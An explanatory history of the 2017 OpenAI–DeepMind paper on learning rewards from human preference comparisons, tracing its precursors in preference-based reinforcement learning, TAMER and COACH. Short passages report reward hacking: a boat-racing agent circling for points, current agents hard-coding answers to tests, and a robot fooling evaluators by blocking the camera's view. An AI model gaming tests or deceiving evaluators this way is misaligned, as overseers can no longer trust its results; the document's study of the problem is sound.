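# Where the 2017 OpenAI–DeepMind work on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences got its ideas

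## What the 2017 paper did

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of on a score written by a programmer. Its best-known early demonstration is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a June 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better.

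Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the paper as the primary reference for the early history of the technique, known as RLHF. Lambert then traces RLHF from the paper to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following language model, and to ChatGPT. Developers now use RLHF as one of several training stages after a language model has learned to predict text. Whether RLHF grew out of an academic branch of machine learning or out of worries about controlling very capable AI affects who deserves credit for it and what its inventors meant it to do.

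### Rewards and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The agent observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, but after many attempts it learns a sensible rule, such as heating below 70 degrees and stopping above. The rule that determines the reward is the reward function, and the rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

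A reward function for a thermostat takes one line to write, but many tasks are harder to specify. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would construct it. A programmer can instead reward something simpler that usually goes along with success, but then the agent maximises that substitute.

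Jack Clark and Dario Amodei had described a case six months earlier, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. An agent that OpenAI trained on the score ended up circling in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei listed human feedback among the possible remedies, and thought a very small amount of it might have stopped the circling.

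The problem persists outside games. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, current AI agents often hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a more encouraging finding that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat.

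Two alternatives to a hand-written reward were already familiar in 2017. One is to demonstrate the task to the agent. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and in imitation learning it copies the behaviour directly. Both need somebody who can perform the task, which is a problem when the task is to control a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human's. The other is to have a person give the rewards while the agent learns. But deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to watch all of it would be too expensive.

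Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the reward implied by people's judgments of a small sample of the agent's behaviour. The agent trained on the network's predictions, which take very little time or compute to produce. They called the network a reward predictor, but such networks are now usually called reward models.

### Three processes at once

The algorithm maintains two things, a policy and a reward model, and improves both through three processes that run side by side.

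In the first process, the policy plays the game or moves the robot, the reward model gives each step a number, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. The one difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is that the reward model changes during training, so behaviour that used to score well may stop doing so. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which shift the policy directly towards actions that turned out well and had already worked in a similar setting. They used advantage actor-critic for Atari and trust region policy optimisation for the robots. They kept settings already known to work with ordinary rewards, apart from one adjustment that encouraged the robots to explore more.

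The second process collects judgments. The algorithm takes trajectory segments, which are short stretches of what the agent observed and did, from the agent's recent activity. A person, called the human overseer, watches two segments as video clips of one to two seconds each and answers that the left is better, the right is better, they tie, or it is impossible to tell. The algorithm discards answers of the last kind and stores the rest.

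The reward model is an ensemble, normally of three networks, each trained on a different random resampling of the answers, with their normalised outputs averaged. To choose which pairs to show the person, the algorithm draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and selects those for which the networks' predictions of the answer differ most.

The third process trains the reward model on the stored answers and sends the updated model back to the first process, which uses it to score the agent's next steps. The person answers questions most often at the start. A quarter of the comparisons in the robot tasks, and 500 in each Atari game, use clips of an untrained policy moving at random. After that the rate of questions falls but never drops to zero, because a more competent agent reaches situations that no earlier clip contained.

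### From choices to numbers

A choice between two clips contains no number, so the algorithm needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Add up the reward model's outputs over all the steps of each clip and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns paired comparisons into scores. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle, so the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. If the clips have totals of 3 and 1, then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, so the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Totals of 13 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters.

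Fitting the reward model means changing its parameters until such predictions agree with the recorded answers as well as they can. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ ln P(1 over 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 over 1) ]

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose clip 2, the values swap, and for a tie both are 0.5. In the example, picking clip 1 adds −ln 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss, while picking clip 2 adds −ln 0.12, about 2.13. The surprising answer adds about seventeen times as much, so it changes the network more, raising its estimate for clip 2 and lowering the one for clip 1.

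Christiano and colleagues made one correction to the formula: they assumed a 10 percent chance that any given answer is random. They did this because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the right answer is, whereas the plain formula makes mistakes almost impossible when the gap in reward is large. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.84. With the correction, no answer has a predicted probability below 0.05, so a single mistaken keypress can add at most about 3.0 to the loss.

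The comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, because adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted preference between clips of equal length. The algorithm normalizes the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

### Robots and Atari games

In most of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward function, so they could measure success exactly, but they hid that function from the agent. They also removed other clues the agent might have used to infer the goal. They blacked out the score in the Atari games and stopped telling the agent when a game had ended or a robot had fallen over, since an abrupt ending is a hint that something went badly.

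The people answering were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The researchers instructed them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in it. They typically answered a question in three to five seconds. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. The instructions also listed what counted as good in each task. For the one-legged Hopper robot, movement to the right mattered most, and height broke ties. So in these benchmark tasks, the contractors were applying a goal the researchers had already put into words.

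The team trained agents on human answers and on simulated ones, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. It compared both with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The curves for simulated answers average five runs per robot task and three per Atari game, while every curve for human answers shows a single run. Because deep reinforcement learning results vary a good deal from run to run, the human results are better evidence that the method can work on a task than of how well it works on average.

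The robot experiments covered eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, including swimming, walking, reaching for a target and balancing a pendulum. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight, though training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The authors guess that the learned reward is more helpful during training because it rewards any behaviour that is usually followed by good results. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where the human-trained agent did much better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot standing upright. For two tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the authors gave the answers because time was short.

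Atari was harder. The team collected 5,500 human answers for each of seven games. With two 25-step clips per answer, these covered about 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a full training run, or roughly half a percent. With simulated answers, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong and approached it slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but did not match it. Human answers did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated ones.

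Two games depart from this pattern in opposite directions. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom receives any reward. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained beat the one trained with the same algorithm on the true score. In Qbert, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level. Simulated answers had worked there, so the problem seems to be that people had trouble interpreting the clips. The authors suggest that a second or two of Qbert is confusing to watch. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter than the paper in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, which named Qbert and Breakout as games where the system "failed to work at all".

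A later experiment gives reason for caution about the Atari scores. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike, Legg, Amodei and colleagues reran the preference-only setup with simulated answers and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and got significantly different results. How well an agent learns from a given set of answers evidently also depends on the algorithm that trains the policy.

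### The backflip

The method is meant to teach behaviors for which no reward function exists, and matching a known reward only checks that it works. The team used 900 answers, given in less than an hour, to teach the Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. They used 800 to teach the two-legged Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

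OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), compares the backflip learned from human feedback with one trained on a hand-written reward. The evaluator spent less than an hour giving feedback, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. A member of the team also wrote a reward function by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by a factor made up of height and a few velocity terms. Writing it took two hours, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

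These demonstrations are striking, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary users than the benchmark tasks are. Leike and colleagues mentioned backflips in the same sentence as training by non-experts, but the paper's own authors gave the answers for all three new behaviours. There was no true reward to measure against, so the only test was whether the videos looked right.

The method's cost was perhaps the more important result. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of Atari training cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage. The method had cut the human attention required by roughly a factor of a thousand. Because human feedback now cost about as much as computing, reducing it further would save little money.

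### What happened when parts were removed

The team removed parts of the algorithm one at a time to find out which mattered, using simulated answers throughout. In the most instructive test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of spreading them out. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

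Leike and colleagues explained that as the agent explores, it reaches situations about which nobody has given feedback, so the reward model has to extrapolate. If the model predicts too much reward for a situation, the agent learns to seek that situation out. The simulated answers in this experiment contained no mistakes, so human error cannot have caused the problem. New comparisons help because they cover situations the agent has recently reached, so a person who sees a pointless rally can rate it lower.

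Human feedback does not help when the evaluator is fooled. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators approved. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which fixed that task but not the general problem.

The other ablations concern how to ask people for feedback. The team preferred comparisons to scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. Comparisons also worked much better than scores as training data on the robot tasks, where the size of rewards varies widely, but neither was consistently better on Atari. Short clips worked much better than single frames for the same number of answers. A longer clip gives the reward model more information but takes longer to watch,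 and below a certain length people spend most of their time working out what is happening. The team aimed for the shortest clip that avoided this problem.

Choosing pairs on which the three networks disagreed worked less well. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" acknowledges that this gave worse results than random choice on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues dropped it a year later after finding no gain over random selection. The method needed the reward model and the continuing supply of questions, but it could do without this way of choosing pairs.

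### Four ways an idea can feed a paper

Work like this can draw on an earlier idea for its motive, its algorithm, or its way of asking people for their preferences. An earlier idea can also be used afterward to describe the result. A single source may have several of these roles, and the evidence for each is different.

A motive is a reason to do the work at all. Christiano and colleagues open with the difficulty of specifying goals and connect it to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, citing, among others, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei and Christiano helped write. Such a concern can be the whole reason for a project without affecting its equations, because it doesn't imply any particular loss function. The best evidence of this motive is what the researchers wrote and said beforehand.

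"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" states that its algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues in preference-based reinforcement learning, the academic field that trains agents from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. This is strong evidence that the methods are similar, but weaker evidence that the algorithm came from those papers, because researchers sometimes find their closest predecessors only when they write the related-work section.

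The way of asking people is separate from what the computer does with their answers. An overseer could rate single actions, rank whole games or choose between short clips, and the same reinforcement learning could follow. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" credits its way of asking people to a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, whose learning procedure was quite unlike its own.

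"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says that the work "could also be seen" as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 model in which a human and a robot play a game with a shared reward, but only the human knows the reward function. This wording doesn't show whether the framework guided the design or the authors found that it fit once the design was done. Settling that would take evidence from before the algorithm existed, or the recollections of the people who built it.

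## The view that the work scaled up academic preference-based reinforcement learning

By 2017, academic researchers had been training agents from comparisons for about six years, and most parts of the 2017 algorithm were already in print. They had asked which of two stretches of behaviour was better, fitted a scoring function to the answers, looked for a policy that scored well, and then asked about the new policy's behaviour. On this view, the 2017 team took a working method and scaled it up to Atari games. Christiano and colleagues say much the same, describing their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning.

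The closest forerunners came from two groups, one at Université Paris-Sud and one at Oregon State University.

### Ranking a robot's demonstrations

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, in Paris, were interested in swarm robotics, where many small, unreliable robots must work together to achieve something. Writing a reward function for one robot is hard when the goal is set for the whole swarm. Demonstrating the task is no easier, because a person can hardly play the part of a single robot and usually doesn't know what each one should do. But an expert who watches two attempts can often tell which went better.

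In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) built a training method on this ability. The robot runs a candidate policy for a fixed number of steps, and the expert ranks the run against earlier ones. The computer fits a scoring function to all the rankings so far, then searches for a new policy that should score well, which the robot runs next. The policies were small neural networks with 121 weights that turned readings from eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors.

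To score a run, the computer first has to describe it. The program groups similar combinations of sensor and motor values into clusters as the robot encounters them, and records the fraction of its time that the robot spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum of these fractions:

J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Here uᵢ is the fraction of time spent in cluster i, and wᵢ is the weight the program has learned for that cluster. Each weight works like a reward for spending one step in the cluster, and the score is roughly the average reward per step. The 2017 reward model has the same underlying structure, since it adds up a reward for every step of a clip.

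Suppose the program groups recurring patterns in the sensor readings into three clusters, which correspond to being near a wall, on open floor and near the target, though it has no information about what they represent. In run A the robot divides its time 60/40/0 between them, and in run B 30/40/30. The expert prefers B. The method requires B to outscore A by at least 1 and finds the smallest weights that achieve this, which are −1.67, 0 and 1.67. Run A then scores −1 and run B scores 0. A new run split 10/50/40 would score 0.5, so the program predicts that the expert would prefer it to both.

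Experts are not always consistent, so the method allows violations but penalises them. If the preferred run leads by d points, the penalty is 1 − d, or zero once d reaches 1. The 2017 loss for a single comparison is ln(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the preferred clip's total minus the other's. When the preferred behaviour leads by 2, the older penalty is 0 and the newer one is 0.13; when it trails by 2, they are 3 and 2.13. Both depend only on the difference between the scores, and both raise the preferred behaviour's score and lower the other's. The newer rule also gives a probability for each answer, but replacing the older rule with it is a small step.

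The search for new policies was less like later work. The program randomly changed the weights of the best policy, tried seven variants at a time and kept the best. It added a bonus for runs that visited different clusters from earlier runs, because a cluster the robot had never visited had a weight of zero, so visiting it would otherwise add nothing to a run's score.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method in a robot simulator, with a program standing in for the expert. In the main test, a robot had to cross a maze with sensors that reached only six centimetres, so all open floor looked alike. It reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. Without the scoring function, the same kind of search had to consult the expert directly about its candidates and needed 140. In a task where two robots had to explore an arena together, the scoring function cut the number of demonstrations by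 a factor of about ten. It did not help on a four-by-four grid, where the preference-based method took about 30 demonstrations to find the best policy and a search for novel behaviour took about 20.

In the maze, filtering out unpromising policies before the expert had to look at them saved human attention. The 2017 reward model saves it in the same way.

### Choosing what to ask

A year later, in *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) changed only how the program picks its next demonstration. The expert now just had to say whether the new demonstration was better than the best one so far.

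Akrour and colleagues' program chooses which run to show the expert by its expected utility of selection, an idea they borrowed from work on recommendation systems. The expert compares the new run with the best so far, the program keeps the winner, and the criterion is the winner's average value under the scoring functions that are still plausible. Suppose the answers so far leave two scoring functions equally plausible, and the best run to date is worth 5 under both. A safe candidate is worth 6 under both, while a risky one is worth 9 under one and 1 under the other, an average of 5. If the program had to settle on a policy now, it should take the safe candidate. But the risky one is better to show the expert, because the winner of that comparison would be worth either 9 or 5, an average of 7, compared with 6 if the program showed the safe candidate.

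The exact average covers every scoring function consistent with the expert's answers, and there are far too many to average directly. APRIL approximates it by solving the fitting problem twice, once assuming the expert will prefer the new run and once assuming the opposite. It then weights the two solutions by how well each fits the earlier answers.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard problems, again with simulated experts. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the other problem, the policy chooses drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over twelve months, and the expert prefers the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. On both, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two rounds on the cancer problem and seven on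 mountain car, but it started from an expert demonstration, which APRIL didn't need. These results are averages over 101 runs, so luck is unlikely to explain them.

The group's next method, described in *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), came closer to the 2017 algorithm. It allowed for mistakes by the user and, on some tasks, trained the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

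In Akrour and colleagues' model of mistakes, the user always picks the better run if the difference in value between two runs is larger than a threshold δ. If the difference z is smaller, the chance of preferring the first run is (δ + z) / 2δ. With δ = 1 and z = 0.5, the user picks the better run 75 percent of the time. Since δ is unknown, the program treats every value up to a fixed limit as equally likely. It keeps a probability distribution over scoring functions instead of a single best guess. Akrour and colleagues also mention two ways to model noisy preferences that are more common, one of which is the Luce–Shepard choice rule. The formula in the 2017 paper is a special case of that rule, so this part of the method was also familiar in the field by 2014.

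The number of comparisons was remarkably small:

- two on average to balance a pole on a cart;
- about 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright;
- about 30 to learn the desired behaviour in a grid world with 25 states;
- 10 to teach Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot, to reach a target pose when the problem had 13 states, and 24 when it had 20.

For the grid and the cart, the team used the learned score as the reward for standard reinforcement learning algorithms. On the bicycle, this approach failed to produce a decent controller, so the team went back to evolutionary search. Optimising a policy against an imperfect learned reward was difficult in practice well before anyone tried it on Atari.

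When the program underestimated how reliable the simulated user was, the user made more mistakes, even though the user's competence had not changed. The program gave the user's answers less weight and learned more slowly, so it kept showing poor runs that were hard to tell apart.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, but the group also applied its approach to a physical robot. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag describe training an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, through direct interaction with a human expert who states preferences between its behaviours.

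### Short clips from the same starting point

All of these methods ask the expert to judge whole runs. A bicycle run in *Programming by Feedback* could last 30,000 time steps, and the moment that made it good or bad might be very short. The Paris group raised this problem at the end of their 2011 paper, remarking that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of a run, and returned to the idea in 2012 and 2014. In the 2014 paper, they imagined a robot that could find out whether the user objected to "my dancing or my running".

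Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State had meanwhile built a method in which an expert sees two short runs that start from the same state and says which is more like the desired behaviour (*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, 2012). In most of their tests a run lasted 10 or 20 steps. For the bicycle they used 300 steps, which is only a few seconds of riding. These short runs are very close to the one- or two-second clips of the 2017 paper.

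The computer uses the answers differently. Wilson and colleagues assume that the expert has a target policy in mind. They measure how far each clip is from what that policy would have done from the same starting state, adding up the differences in states and actions at every step. In their model, the expert probably prefers the closer clip, and the probability rises with the difference between the two distances. Each answer is therefore evidence about the target policy itself. The program starts with a broad probability distribution over possible target policies, narrows it after every answer and finally adopts the most probable policy it has found. It uses no reward function and does no reinforcement learning.

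They tried two ways of choosing questions. The first draws two policies from the program's current distribution and looks for a starting state from which the two would behave very differently. The second generates a set of possible questions and estimates how much the answer to each would change the distribution. The second was slightly better on every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation.

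How much the choice of questions mattered depended heavily on the task. On mountain car, 50 carefully selected questions did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random questions often showed two nearly identical clips. On the acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing itself up into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough to find the target policy. Careful selection also made little difference on the bicycle task. Given these differences, it is less surprising that the 2017 paper had mixed results from asking about clips on which its reward models disagreed, and that doing so sometimes did harm.

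An automated expert with a hand-designed target policy answered all the questions. The method depends on a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and someone has to specify which starting states are sensible. For example, if the bicycle is already falling over, no policy can save it and the two clips look the same.

### Ratings, rankings and scores elsewhere in the field

A second branch of the field used no scores. A group at Darmstadt and Marburg presented its first version of this approach in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011), which appeared in the same conference volume as the first Paris paper. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gives the fuller account.

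Their program takes a state, tries one action, follows its current policy from there, and then does the same with another action. If the runs that begin with the first action win clearly more often, it records that this action is better in that state. It learns from many such records to rank the available actions in every state. This lets it learn from states where no action is clearly best. In a pole-balancing task with nine actions, a standard method could use only 27 percent of the states it sampled, while the preference-based method could use 78 percent.

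Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to avoid numerical rewards that nobody can justify. An earlier study of cancer treatment had set the reward for a patient's death at −60, which they call rather arbitrary. In their own version, the preferences came from a rule rather than from doctors. Under this rule, a simulated patient's survival is better than death. Between two survivors, one treatment counts as better only if it is at least as good on both tumour size and toxicity, and otherwise the two may be impossible to compare. The resulting policy had a lower death rate among 200 simulated patients than four fixed doses or random dosing.

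Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward function and trained on it, so they did not follow this branch. Two other papers they cite also learned rewards.

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, asked a human expert about a subset of a robot's attempts to grasp objects. A reward learner and an ordinary policy learner ran together, and changes in the policy determined the next questions for the expert. In this respect the method may be the closest forerunner of the 2017 design, which also takes the clips for its next questions from the agent's latest behaviour. In a later version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) represented the reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty along with each prediction, and added a test in which a real robot swung up a pendulum.

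*Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to learn a reward function from recorded behaviour. An expert gives each run an overall score, and a technique related to least-squares regression estimates the reward function from the scores. The runs can come from any policy, good or bad, so a company could have an expert score the logs of a system already in use. El Asri and colleagues considered the method suitable for improving a spoken dialogue system. This was reward learning from human judgments of language-based behaviour a year before the 2017 paper, although the judgments were scores rather than comparisons.

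### Trainers who respond as they watch

In an older line of work, a human trainer praises or criticises the agent while it acts. The best-known method is TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads each signal of approval or disapproval over the last few pairs of states and actions. It learns to predict the signal the trainer would give for any action in any state, then takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

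TAMER learned a model of human approval eight years before the 2017 paper, but used it differently. A reward in reinforcement learning covers only the present step, so the agent has to work out which actions lead to good rewards later. A TAMER agent leaves that to the trainer. If a robot turns towards a distant door and the trainer approves, the trainer has already considered where the turn will lead. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that TAMER interprets feedback as samples of the optimal action-value function, which gives the total reward to expect after an action if the agent behaves perfectly from then on.

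COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, instead assumes that trainers respond to improvement, so the meaning of their feedback depends on what the agent currently does. Suppose one action is worth 8 and another 5, and the agent chooses each half the time, for an average of 6.5. The better action is then 1.5 above average and deserves praise. Once the agent always chooses it, the average rises to 8 and the action is no better than usual, so a trainer may stop praising it without having changed their mind. TAMER would count that silence against the action, while COACH treats it as a sign that the agent is doing as well as expected. COACH estimates the difference between an action's value and the policy's average, which is called the advantage.

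Comparisons avoid this ambiguity. A person can say which of two clips is better without judging them against how well the agent usually does, and the answer stays useful after the policy changes. The 2017 algorithm can therefore store old answers in a database and keep fitting the reward model to them.

Christiano and colleagues point out that in COACH the agent learns only during episodes in which the trainer gives feedback, which would take too long to be practical for Atari. With TAMER, the agent could in principle have kept learning from the learned model without the trainer, but TAMER's designers had used it in much simpler settings, where the agent could learn a good policy fairly quickly.

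### What the 2017 team kept and what it changed

The table puts the four main forerunners next to the 2017 paper.

| Work | What the person judges | What the computer fits | How it finds a policy | Judgments used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Whole runs | Linear score | Evolutionary search | 39 demonstrations in the maze |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | A whole run against the best so far | Linear score | Search guided by expected utility of selection | About 15 |
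| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Two short clips with the same start | Distribution over target policies | Takes the most probable policy found | 25 on acrobot, 50 on mountain car |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | A whole run against the best so far | Distribution over linear scores | Reinforcement learning or evolutionary search | 2 to 30 |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two short clips | Several neural networks | Deep reinforcement learning | 700 for robots, 5,500 for Atari |

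The 2017 algorithm combines the cycle used by Akrour's group in Paris with the kind of question used in Oregon, which asked people to compare short clips. It kept comparisons, a reward that adds up over time, and repeated questions about the policy as it improved. Replacing whole runs with clips made each answer much quicker to give. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time.

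"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" did not assume that the system could be reset to any chosen state, so it couldn't keep Wilson's shared starting point. Its two clips usually begin in different situations, and one may look better because of what happened before it started. This makes a person's answer harder to interpret, but the experiments still worked.

The reward model had to change more thoroughly. Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the main weakness of their clusters was that their number grows exponentially as they become finer. Eight infrared sensors produced fewer than a thousand clusters, but Atari images would have produced far too many. A neural network can learn directly from the images which differences matter. Christiano and colleagues describe the features in the earlier work as hand-coded. That seems fair for the nine features that represented the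 cart and pole in 2014, but the clusters in the earlier papers came automatically from the agent's sensor and motor data.

Deep reinforcement learning forced a change in the order of work. In the Paris methods, the program finishes searching for the best next policy before a person answers another question. That is reasonable when the search takes a minute, but repeating it for every question is impractical when training takes a day. The 2017 algorithm therefore runs three processes simultaneously, and the questions are about clips that the agent has already produced in training.

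The ensemble of reward models replaces the probability distributions of the earlier methods. A program can calculate which scoring functions remain plausible when the score is linear and there are only a few dozen answers. That calculation is infeasible for a large neural network, so disagreement within the ensemble serves as a rough substitute.

### Whether "scaling up" is a fair description

Akrour (2024), a researcher from the older field, discusses these changes in a retrospective talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*. He counts the 2017 work among the first deep versions of preference-based reinforcement learning, and groups it with his own 2014 paper as methods that go from preferences to rewards to reinforcement learning. But he also lists what he calls the main "concessions" the team made to get there.

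His first concession is that the algorithm no longer designs its questions. It picks from available clips, which may not be varied enough. The second is that it represents uncertainty with three networks, which may capture it poorly. The third is that it chooses questions by disagreement among the networks, which he considers too exploratory. If two clips are both far worse than anything the agent now does, and the networks disagree about which is less bad, the algorithm may well select them for comparison, although the answer would hardly help it find a better policy. Expected utility of selection would give such a question a low value.

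The concessions concern the part of the method that the Paris group had worked on hardest, choosing the next demonstration. This was the whole difference between the 2011 method and APRIL, and it was central again in 2014. Christiano and colleagues say they would ideally have chosen questions by the expected value of the information, and they cite APRIL for the idea, but they left it to future work. Their algorithm is therefore closer to the simple cycle of 2011, with Wilson's clips added, than to the refined methods that followed.

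According to Akrour, current deep methods need more than 500 answers, orders of magnitude more than older methods that design their questions. He thinks this is too many for some uses, such as adapting a farming assistant to an individual farmer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer work, which learns from raw images rather than from a handful of useful features. The 2017 paper also includes a simple pole-balancing task, which the team chose to represent the difficulty of earlier research. The fewest answers they tried on it was 350, while the 2014 method needed two comparisons. But the team didn't look for the minimum, so this doesn't show how few answers the 2017 method needed.

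In one respect the 2017 team did more than scale up earlier work, because they also used feedback from real people. The main experiments by Akrour's and Wilson's groups used programs that answered according to a known rule. Unlike people, these programs don't get bored, misread a clip or reward something the researcher forgot to mention. Christiano and colleagues openly doubted that Wilson's method would work with real human feedback at all. In their own experiments, only the answers from real people exposed the problem with Qbert.

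The description is accurate for the central cycle of comparing, fitting a reward and training on it. But the team simplified the academic method so that it could scale, and as a result needed more human answers, each of which took little effort to give. The description is therefore misleading if it suggests that they ran the best academic method of the day on bigger computers.

### How later histories draw the line

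Kaufmann and colleagues state the academic lineage most firmly in their survey. They trace modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which they say Akrour's group and Cheng's group introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF came later, in papers about language models from 2021 and 2022, and at first referred to the same idea of learning from relative judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues now use it more broadly, to include not just the comparisons and rankings of preference-based reinforcement learning but also scores, corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language.

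Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the survey's four authors, also co-wrote the 2011 paper by Cheng's group and its 2012 successor. He therefore helped to found the field from which the survey derives RLHF, which makes the survey's history partly a participant's account. The published algorithms support most of it. The survey's authors say that their boundaries between the terms rest on their own interpretation of current usage.

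The survey's criteria also show how much had changed by 2017. It concentrates on methods that learn a separate reward model and don't make the agent wait for the human. By that standard, the Paris methods of 2011 and 2012 are precursors of RLHF rather than early examples of it, because the robot could not continue until the expert had ranked its last run.

Lambert's textbook, which he revised in 2026, gives TAMER an early place in the history. But Kaufmann and colleagues class TAMER among early methods that learn directly from human rewards, and trace modern RLHF to the work on preferences. The disagreement is mostly about which feature is essential. The history starts by 2009, with TAMER, if the essential feature is a learned model of human approval that guides an agent, and in 2011 if it is learning from comparisons. A reader who cares most about training a policy by reinforcement learning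 on a reward fitted to comparisons would probably start with *Programming by Feedback*, from 2014.

### What a shared algorithm cannot explain

None of these histories explains why safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind took up the method. The academic groups had their own reasons. Akrour's group wanted to train robots to do tasks that nobody could specify or demonstrate, and by 2014 it was presenting the approach as a new way to program computers. Fürnkranz's group wanted to avoid arbitrary numerical rewards. In his 2024 talk, Akrour emphasises personalisation and remarks that the 2017 experiments defeated that purpose by dividing the questions among several people. This was hardly a drawback for Christiano and colleagues, because their contractors were all supposed to be teaching the same task.

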